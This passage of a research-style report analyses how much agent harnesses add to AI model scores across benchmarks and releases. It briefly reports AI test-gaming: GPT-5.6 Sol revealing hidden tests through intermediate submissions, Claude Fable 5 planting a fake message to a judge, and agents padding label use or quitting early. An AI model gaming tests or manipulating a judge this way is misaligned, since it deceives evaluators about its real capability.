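The faulty runs also make the size of the gain uncertain. The fault affected only the planning harnesses and occurred after a failed web fetch, typically when the harness had shortened a long transcript and removed the page's address. Long runs are probably harder than average, so excluding the faulty runs overstates the gain from those harnesses, while counting them all as failures understates it. On that reasoning, planner-actor-rater added between 14 and 28 points to Opus's score at Level 2. When the faulty runs are counted as failures, Opus gained 14.0 points, Haiku 11.2 and Sonnet 9.7, and chance could easily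 produce differences that small.

Starace also switched reasoning off for every model, contrary to the registered plan, because its cost was unpredictable. A planning step makes the model write out its thoughts before it acts, which a reasoning model does anyway. Some of the gain could come from this chain-of-thought effect and would shrink with reasoning on. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are also different sizes of model from roughly the same period, so the study cannot show how a gain changes from one release to the next.

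### Workplace tasks

In a larger test, stronger models did depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet and then a report based on it. Models with higher average scores tended to show less variation between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76).

That correlation is stronger because of one weak model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. The scores of the other nine models each varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is −0.67, which is borderline statistically significant for nine models.

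The scores also give partial credit, and the choice of harness can matter more when only perfect work counts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied by less than 7 points across harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed perfectly varied by 9 points. For GLM-5.3, that share varied by 13.5 points. A strong model gets most of a task right in any reasonable harness, but the harness can still affect whether it gets all of it right.

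Two other studies include successive releases of a model. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in four harnesses on long workflows that involve several languages. Both models did best in Claude Code and worst in Codex.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Difference, points | Difference, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.2 | 79.7 | 18.5 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8 | 92.3 | 22.5 | 1.65 |

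With Codex as the baseline, the newer model recovered 46% of the old gain, so it did not overtake Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The gain grew by 22% in points and 80% in logits. However, Codex is OpenAI's product and a poor substitute for a minimal harness. Training inside Claude Code is one possible reason the gain grew. By comparison, GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across the same four harnesses.

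In the other pair of models, the effect of the harness appeared to shrink. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how often banking assistants complied with conduct rules in five harnesses, on 156 cases each. The choice of harness significantly affected compliance for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (p = 0.003) but had no detectable effect for its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (p = 0.92). This contrast in significance does not show that the two models differ. A direct test of whether harness effects varied among the study's four models gave p = 0.07, so the evidence for shrinkage is only suggestive.

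### The time horizon measure

For long tasks, METR reports a time horizon instead of a percentage score. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete with 50% probability. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, and the agent is usually several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them.

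METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

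GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve also lets us compare time horizons with ordinary harness gains. The 80% time horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% one, which implies a β of about 0.86. Doubling h then multiplies the odds of success on any task by 1.8, a gain of 0.6 logits. A harness that doubles a model's time horizon therefore helps about as much as one that raises its score from 40% to 55%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in the original trend. At that rate, model progress would match the gain from such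 a harness in four months.

That conversion assumes that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that this assumption fails, because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

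### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

METR normally tries several harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a suitable one for each model. Critics suspected that its usual choices, ReAct and Triframe, understated what models could do in products that companies had developed extensively. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

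Triframe uses several subagents to choose each action. An adviser first suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated one. Codex is a simpler loop with a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search code or plan. Both products use much longer prompts than METR's harnesses and encourage the model to keep a to-do list.

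METR tested the differences with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results at random and recalculates both time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe, but significance at the usual 5% level would require a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

These percentages measure how often each harness came out ahead, not by how much, so a moderate difference remains possible. METR's estimates are imprecise. For example, it estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Comparing harnesses on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both results.

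METR had allowed 8 million tokens per run for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus's results in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near the limit, so the product harnesses might have run out of tokens. METR therefore repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

Some mistakes in the transcripts seem to come from running a conversational product with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more work. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, might moderately improve the product harnesses.

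METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement either time. Because Claude Code never clearly helped on these tasks, the result for recent models doesn't show that they have absorbed what it adds.

The GPT-5 result is also weak evidence about minimal harnesses, because Triframe is an elaborate one. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. So at least one leading model of 2025 still seemed to gain from an elaborate harness on long tasks, although not from its own developer's harness.

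### Newer models on long tasks

Later comparisons mostly agree that a developer's own harness has no general advantage. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private coding tasks, testing each model in its developer's harness and in a neutral one. Average scores differed by only 1.25 points between harnesses, in opposite directions for the two models.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models on three sets of computer tasks. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on general terminal use and professional workflows, but it trailed OpenHands by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of 63 hard command-line tasks. Codex was not the best harness for GPT-6 Astra on any of the three sets.

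Even with these models, the harness could matter a great deal. The table shows how Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did on Terminal-Bench 4 in OpenHands and in PI, a much leaner harness.

| Model | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 60.3 |

Part of the explanation is that PI does not set a time limit on shell commands by default, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. This happened in 34 runs across two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, so it had little need for a harness that supplied them. It has absorbed this part of a harness, while some equally recent models have not.

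OpenHands has the opposite problem, because it ends a run after the model repeats the same failed action several times. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 kept requesting a file edit without supplying the new text. On one task, Kimi had worked out a design when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed in two other harnesses.

How much a model's score varied between harnesses also depended on how hard the tasks were. On the terminal-use tasks, the models scored between 51% and 66% in the four harnesses that ran every model. The scores of Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra varied by only 7 and 5 points on these tasks, less than those of the other three models. On Terminal-Bench 4, Opus 5's score varied the most, by 27 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's varied by only 6 points, but it never solved more than 6 of the 63 tasks. This is similar to Starace's result, in which Opus's performance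 depended on the harness at Level 2 but not at Level 1. A harness can't make much difference on tasks that a model almost always solves or almost always fails, and as models improve, the tasks between these extremes are harder ones.

METR's own comparison is difficult to repeat on the newest models, partly because its February suite cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Cheating also complicates the comparison. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct in June 2026, the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the time horizon was beyond the reliable range if such attempts counted as successes, and much lower if they counted as failures. A harness that makes cheating easier could therefore appear better or worse depending on the scoring rule.

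*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were weaker where success depended on judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

### Learning a hidden judge's preferences

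The largest gain from prompts and harness changes on a recent model came on a task with no obvious finishing point. The research group Fulcrum designed a type of problem, described in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, in which an agent has to work out a judge's hidden scoring criteria. The agent submits a policy, for example a prompt for another model. That model uses the policy to produce samples, and the judge scores them. Each score uses one label from a fixed budget. The judge then scores the agent's final policy on new samples.

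In Fulcrum's main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote poems from the agent's prompts, and another copy of Opus 4.6 was the judge. When left alone, agents tended to stop early. As the label budget grew, they used more labels but a smaller share of the budget.

Fulcrum first added a prompt to tell the agent that the judge's preferences could be learned, that the best possible prompt would score about 9, and that 4 was far from the best. It also advised the agent to look for very different hypotheses, run controlled comparisons and study both high- and low-scoring poems.

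The researchers then added handoffs. Whenever the agent submitted its work, the harness ended the run and started a fresh agent in the same workspace. The new agent received the saved prompt, a summary from its predecessor and all the earlier results. Together, handoffs and the prompt about doubled Opus 4.6's score at every budget.

With a budget of 1,000 labels, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.133 to 0.412 after the researchers added only a single sentence stating that high scores were possible. This effect is as striking as some of the early chain-of-thought results, even though GPT-5.5 is a 2026 model.

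Forcing the agent to continue worked badly. In one version, the harness intercepted every submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with the largest budget, the agent eventually insisted that it had run out of ideas or already had the best solution. These runs left more than half of their labels unused on average. In another version, the agent could not finish until it had used 95% of its labels. It met this requirement mostly by rescoring old prompts in very large batches.

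Two more ideas failed. One was a manager agent that divided the budget among subagents and reviewed their experiments. The other was a long prompt that urged the agent to really try but didn't mention the task.

Frequent compaction, however, was about as effective as handoffs. Both keep the agent's context short, and Fulcrum suspects that models make less effort when the transcript is long. To test this, the researchers split a budget of 1,000 labels into five portions of 200 and gave each portion to a fresh agent. Ordinary agents already used nearly all 1,000 labels, so the resets could not help by increasing label use, but scores still rose. The agents with resets or compaction used about 2.4 times as many tokens as ordinary agents, thinking longer about each result.

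The doubling therefore required more tokens. The agents with resets improved at about the same rate per token as those with only the prompt, but scored higher because they kept going. A fair comparison, with equal token use, would show a smaller gain from handoffs, or perhaps none.

The prompt also told the model that a score of 9 out of 10 was achievable, and users often lack this kind of information. A scientist looking for a better battery material, for example, cannot tell an agent what score the best material would achieve. If the model gave up because it thought 4 was about as good as possible, telling it about the 9 corrected that belief. That gain may not carry over to research where nobody knows the limit. The experiments also used only five hidden judges, all scoring poems, so it is unclear how general the results are.

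### Effort, ability and training

A harness can help a model by making it do more work or by letting it do something it otherwise could not. In Fulcrum's experiments, most of the gain from handoffs came from the model doing more work. That cannot explain the gains on GAIA, where the planning harnesses used fewer tool calls and about a third fewer output tokens than ReAct. Better search tools or planning probably made each step more useful. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 gained nothing noticeable even from four times the token budget, so a harness that only made it work longer would have helped little.

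A harness can also make success more consistent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on 36 long AI research tasks, three times each, in Claude Code, OpenCode and each model's own harness. No model's best-of-three score differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores differed more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) also concludes that better harnesses mainly improve reliability on discovery tasks, although it includes its own harness in the comparison. Greater reliability helps a user who gets only one attempt, but the best of several attempts is more relevant to testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

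Training probably explains much of the difference between METR's results and Fulcrum's. A model trained heavily on automatically graded software tasks has learned when to keep working and when to stop. A hidden judge gives noisy scores and no signal that the job is done, so a model may default to submitting something respectable. But the two sets of tasks differ in so many other ways that this is hard to confirm. Hu and colleagues' experiments on whole programs, where the agent must likewise decide how much to explore, also showed a gain on strong models.

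If missing practice is the cause, the effort gain should be easy to absorb, because developers could train for persistence by rewarding improvement over long, open-ended runs. GPT-5.5 had evidently not absorbed it by June 2026. According to posts on Backlist, the newer Claude Fable 5 did better than every other model in Fulcrum's tests when labels were scarce. It was also the only model Fulcrum saw trying to cheat, by having the poem writer insert a fake message to the judge. Fable 5's lead shows that it uses a few labels well, but only a comparison of runs with and without handoffs would show whether it still needs a harness to keep it working.

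## What public leaderboards show

Public leaderboards cover more combinations of models and harnesses than any single experiment, and they confirm that the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. They are less useful for measuring how quickly model updates absorb harness gains, because they rarely include results for successive models in the same two harnesses. The best example comes from a set of visual puzzles, where a new model without a harness matched a rival model's best score with a harness within a month. A harness then added almost as much to the new model's score as it had to the rival's.

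### Models and harnesses on HAL

Researchers at Princeton run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests models on coding, web browsing, customer service and scientific work. HAL typically runs a model twice on each benchmark, once in a harness made for that benchmark and once in a generalist harness, where the model takes every action by writing Python code. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used HAL's scores and costs for 18 models on eight benchmarks to ask whether models or harnesses account for more of the differences. Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance.

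They converted each accuracy to logits and fitted the equation

logit(accuracy) = benchmark + b · ln(price)

where "benchmark" is a separate constant for each set of tasks and b measures how accuracy rises with spending. After an adjustment for the number of terms, this equation explained 0.519 of the variance. They then added a constant for each model and noted how much more the equation explained. Next they removed the model constants, added one for each harness instead, and compared the two improvements. Harnesses improved the fit more than models did.

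The benchmark constants have to be added to the regression first because most of HAL's harnesses run on only one benchmark. Without them, the regression would attribute high scores on easy tasks to the harness.

The result is weaker than it sounds. Better models usually cost more, so the price term accounts for some of the difference between models, leaving less for the model constants to capture. Each model also has one constant for all eight benchmarks, even if the model is good at coding and bad at browsing. A specialist harness's constant mostly has to fit only that harness's own benchmark, which is easier.

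HAL's generalist harness is also a poor baseline, at least for coding. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL's results on a small sample of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in the generalist harness and 68% in SWE-agent, and GPT-5 scored 12% and 46%. In the Qwen team's tests on the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent, so a harness of about a hundred lines of code would probably have closed the model's whole gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of baseline.

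### A hundredfold difference in price

In each of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks, an agent receives the code from a scientific paper, gets it to run and answers questions about the results. Gundlach and colleagues report that switching from a generalist to a specialist harness can sometimes achieve the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance tenfold each year. At that rate, the overtaking-time formula, with price in place of compute, equates a hundredfold saving to two years of progress.

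Gaps that large are hard to find among the leaderboard's own entries. *CORE-Bench Hard* lists the total cost of each run, and the cheapest run to reach a given accuracy in one harness costs at most about six times as much as the cheapest in another. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 46.7% in Claude Code for $66, while the cheapest run to do at least as well in HAL's specialist harness, CORE-Agent, cost $412. A sixfold saving is worth a little over nine months of price progress, so two years looks like an upper limit.

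Even the sixfold figure is uncertain, because HAL calculates costs without the discount providers give on repeated text. This makes a harness that resends a long transcript look more expensive than it is.

### Harnesses that help some models and hurt others

On ScienceAgentBench, a specialist harness that lets the model debug its own code consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, switching from the generalist harness to one made for web research helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues call the first pattern a "rising tide" and the second "turbulent", and found them about equally often.

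A turbulent harness changes how the models rank. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between model rankings under the two GAIA harnesses was only 0.17, so a random pair of models kept its order with probability (1 + 0.17)/2, or about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who uses such a harness can't assume it will help the next model and has to test it again at every upgrade.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that they have too little data over time to say whether harnesses have improved or how much room for improvement remains. They personally expect harnesses to stay at least as important as they are now.

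Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, does draw a trend from similar data. Across 64 pairs of runs with the same model in different harnesses, mostly from HAL, the median difference in score was 15.6 points. The difference grew by 2.6 points per year of model release date. That comes to about 4 points over the 18 months the models span, and Donahue gives no margin of error. For the pairs from SWE-bench, Donahue compared each model's highest and lowest scores. A model with more entries will tend to have a wider range, even if the harness affects it no more than it affects other models.

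### Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard

Donahue also reports that Claude Code's advantage over CORE-Agent grew with each Claude generation, from 17.8 points to 24.4 and then 35.6. Such a trend would be a clear counterexample to absorption. The three figures match HAL's listings for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code*, but the listings also include a fourth model, Claude Opus 4.1, that does not fit the trend.

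| Model | Release | CORE-Agent | CORE-Agent, high reasoning | Claude Code | Gain over CORE-Agent | Gain over the better CORE-Agent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 17.8 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 42.2 | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37.8 | 44.4 | 62.2 | 24.4 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 77.8 | 35.6 | 35.6 |

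Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks. Even the rise in the gain from 17.8 points for Sonnet 4 to 35.6 for Opus 4.5 could be chance, because its standard error is about 14 points if the runs are independent. The 35.6-point gain for Opus 4.5 is the most convincing result in the table, at nearly four times its standard error.

Claude Code had raised Sonnet 4's score, and Sonnet 4.5 achieved half that gain with CORE-Agent, so it still scored below Sonnet 4 with Claude Code. Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent had passed that combination a month earlier, scoring 51.1% against 46.7%, but at six times the cost. The newer Opus 4.5 scored below both of those results when run with CORE-Agent.

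The jump surprised HAL's developers. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), they suggest two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

The leaderboard offers some evidence that HAL's harnesses limited Opus 4.5's performance. In the generalist harness, Opus 4.5 scored 33.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from nine months earlier, reached 37.8% with high reasoning. A newer model would normally score higher, so the harness was probably limiting it. CORE-Agent's instructions can't be the full explanation, because Opus 4.5 also scored low in the generalist harness, which isn't made for this benchmark. Both harnesses use the smolagents library, whose way of having models act may suit recent Claude models badly.

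Joint training could still explain part of the gain, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that only Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the harness to match. But METR found no advantage for Claude Code over a plain ReAct loop with the same model, Opus 4.5, on its long software tasks. If training had made Opus 4.5 generally better in Claude Code, some of that advantage should have appeared on METR's tasks. A weak comparison harness on CORE-Bench Hard would explain both results better. Running another company's model in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard would help settle the question, because Anthropic's training could not explain a similar gain.

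Extra spending does not explain the result either, since Opus 4.5 cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent. The leaderboard also lists a 95.5% score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, after HAL's developers corrected grading errors in eight tasks and removed a ninth. Comparing that score with CORE-Agent's 42.2% would exaggerate the gain, because the CORE-Agent score comes from the uncorrected grader.

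### Separating the model from the harness

On most leaderboards, entrants choose both the model and the harness, so a simple average of each harness's scores is misleading. Suppose harness A has one entry, a strong model that scores 70, and harness B has two, the same strong model at 65 and a weak one at 45. B's average is 55, so A looks 15 points better, but the difference on the model they share is 5 points. A fair method has to compare harnesses using the models they have in common.

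*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, develops a statistical method for separating the effect of the harness from that of the model and applies it to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. It found that picking the best harness improved scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses worked better with some models than with others.

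Zhang and colleagues write this kind of separation as a sum. If B is the score of a model M in a harness H, then across all combinations

Var(B) = Var over M of (average over H) + Var over H of (average over M) + interaction

The first term measures how much models differ when we average over harnesses, and the second measures how much harnesses differ when we average over models. The interaction is the remainder, which is large when harnesses are turbulent in Gundlach and colleagues' sense.

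The relative sizes of the model and harness terms depend on which models are in the sample. Zhang and colleagues note that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from switching to Claude Code. But the six scores are close because the sample includes only leading models. Adding one from two years earlier would make the model term much larger, so the harness matters as much as the model only among models with similar abilities. None of these calculations measures change over time. To find out whether the harness term is shrinking, someone would have to repeat them for each generation of models.

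On Terminal-Bench, time limits account for some of the harness effect. According to Guo and colleagues, official entries must run each task five times and may not extend the time limits or add memory. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to the harness Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but that a larger budget per task closed the gap. The model could therefore solve those tasks in Terminus 2 but needed more time than the limits allowed. A new model that works faster might recover nearly 30 points without learning to do anything that Codex does.

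The same paper reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking nearly unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.958). Task defects can therefore have little effect on rankings and still make a calculation of shrinkage unreliable, because shrinkage depends on differences of a few points.

### ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025

In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles suit a refinement harness because the harness can check the model's proposed solution against the example pairs and have the model revise it until it fits them.

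On 5 December 2025, ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, announced that it had verified such a harness, built by the startup Poetiq on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Six days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported nearly the same score for GPT-5.2 without Poetiq's harness. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives OpenAI's costs, taken from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Setup | Score | Cost per task |
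|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |

With Gemini 3 Pro as the old model, GPT-5.2 Thinking recovered 95% of the harness gain and GPT-5.2 Pro recovered 101%. The top three scores are too close to distinguish with only 120 tasks. GPT-5.2 Thinking cost a sixteenth as much as Gemini 3 Pro with the harness.

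Six days is too short to be an absorption time, since OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.2 well before ARC Prize's announcement. Gemini 3 Pro's score was public by 18 November, a little over three weeks before GPT-5.2 came out. Even that gap mostly reflects when two competing companies released their models.

An earlier case took longer. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a harness by Jeremy Berman that evolves written instructions scored 29.4% in September 2025, at about $30 per task. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro beat that score without a harness about two months later, for less than a dollar per task. Both intervals are shorter than the four to sixteen months that the compute-based formula gives for typical techniques.

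Training on similar puzzles may be one reason for the speed. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 52.9% on ARC, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. That is a gain of 1.7 logits, compared with 0.2 on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2 also ran with a higher reasoning setting, but it did so on both benchmarks. ARC Prize had already noticed that Gemini 3 used ARC's standard colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention them, and concluded that the model had probably been trained on a lot of ARC data, intentionally or not.

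GPT-5.2 Pro may also contain something like a harness. OpenAI does not disclose how Pro works, and it could be running several attempts or a refinement loop on OpenAI's servers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, expect general harness improvements to move behind the interfaces of commercial models. Customers would see a better model, but the company would still be paying to run the harness. A hidden harness is less likely to explain the score of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost only $1.90 per task.

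Poetiq's harness still helped with GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported on 25 December that Poetiq had reached 75% with GPT-5.2 on the public puzzles, for under $8 each. Symbolica (2026), a company with a competing harness, puts GPT-5.2 alone at 53.3% on the full public set. On these figures, the harness added 21.7 percentage points to GPT-5.2, compared with 23 to Gemini 3 Pro. That gain is 6% smaller in percentage points but no smaller in logits.

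This comparison is imperfect because the Gemini results come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, while the GPT-5.2 results come from public ones. Poetiq also changed its prompt and code between the two tests. Symbolica's main figure for GPT-5.2 covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles. If the missing 13 count as failures in the 53.3%, GPT-5.2 scored about 60% on the rest, and the harness's gain could have shrunk by as much as a third. Still, a company that dropped the harness when GPT-5.2 overtook it would have given up at least 15 points.

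### Two official harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The newest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep written notes between moves but discards its private reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed the effect of discarding the reasoning of a model trained to keep it. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

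ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with the same two features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the one with OpenAI's features. Astra easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol even when only Sol had the features, but the gain from adding them grew from 25 points for Sol to 36 for Astra. The two models played different games, so the exact size of that increase is uncertain. Astra's games were harder, so the difference in games doesn't explain its higher score.

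This is stronger evidence for the effect of joint training than the CORE-Bench results, because OpenAI confirms that it trains its models with retained reasoning. The standard harness removes that reasoning, which Astra has learned to rely on. ARC Prize still defends the standard harness as a common test for all developers' models, but it now publishes both scores. If it does this for every new model, its leaderboard will provide the four scores needed to measure shrinkage, although Astra already scores so high in the better harness that its successor will have almost no room to improve there.

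### Biases in public entries

Few people will publish a harness that scored worse than the plain model, so the best public score with a harness overstates what a typical harness adds. Timing also skews comparisons between models. A new model's baseline score usually appears at release, and the tuned harnesses follow over the next few months, so a comparison soon after release will tend to overstate how much the gain from harnesses has shrunk.

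Entrants also tune their harnesses to the benchmark. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes several teams optimising directly for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and reports a failed attempt to reproduce the leading score with Claude Opus 4.6, 81.8%, from the public code. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) distinguishes harnesses made with knowledge of particular games from those that contain general strategies for this kind of game, and excludes both from official scores. ARC Prize's own entry on the community leaderboard, with as much human knowledge as possible built into the harness, scored 95.3% on the public games, while the general-purpose OpenClaw, which ARC Prize also adapted, scored 5.2%.

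A harness full of ready-made strategies can keep its lead until developers train a model on the same kind of task, so that lead may be weak evidence about harnesses for ordinary work.

Leaderboards also mix harness versions, which is hard to avoid because OpenCode and Codex release updates often. Snorkel AI's code quality leaderboard records the versions, listing GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex 0.145.0 and GPT-6 Astra with both 0.153.3 and 0.159.2. Since a new model usually runs in a newer version, any improvement in the harness raises the new model's measured gain and can hide shrinkage in that gain. The two Astra entries also differ in reasoning effort, so even with the version numbers, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between their scores comes from Codex.

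## What developers report when they change models

Developers who maintain a harness sometimes describe which parts they removed when a new model came out. In the best-documented case, a coding harness at Anthropic, two parts became unnecessary after about two months each and two others stayed useful. Elsewhere, developers deleted most of their harness and saw results hold or improve. These accounts give details and dates but lack a control group, because hardly anyone ran the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. Most of the writers also sell models, harnesses or agents.

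### Anthropic's harness through three models

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) introduced a harness that builds an application over many sessions. Prabaker and Wilson explain how it works in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026). A first agent turns the user's request into a list of features. A second agent reads the saved notes, checks that the application still runs, builds one feature, tries it out in a browser and saves the code. If any features remain, the harness starts a new session with an empty context window.

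The harness used these resets partly because its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish its work early as its context window filled up, a behavior known as "context anxiety". Resets solved this but added tokens, delay and code. Compaction did not solve it, because the same conversation continued and the behavior could continue with it.

Rajasekaran (2026), a member of Anthropic's Labs team, reports in *Harness design for long-running application development* that Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit. Rajasekaran therefore dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also reports that the resets had become "dead weight" with Opus 4.5.

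The new harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built the application in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded each sprint. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it, with 27 criteria for one level editor. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

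Rajasekaran tested this harness against a single agent, giving both a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Gertler and colleagues cite these runs. The harness run cost $200, over 20 times as much as the single-agent run. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness's version had far more features and a playable game, although its physics were rough and one level had a wall too high to jump over.

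When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. This time the request was for a music-production program, which took about 4 hours and cost about $124. That is 38% cheaper than the game maker, but the two programs are too different to infer much about the harness from the saving. Rajasekaran also describes no solo run of Opus 4.6 on the same request, so readers can't calculate the harness gain for the newer model.

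### How long each part lasted

The models' release dates show roughly how long the resets and sprints lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* and *Claude Opus 4.5* give the dates for the first two models, and the programmer and blogger Willison gives the date for Opus 4.6.

| Part | Model that needed it | Model that did not | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 56 days |
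| Sprints | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 73 days |

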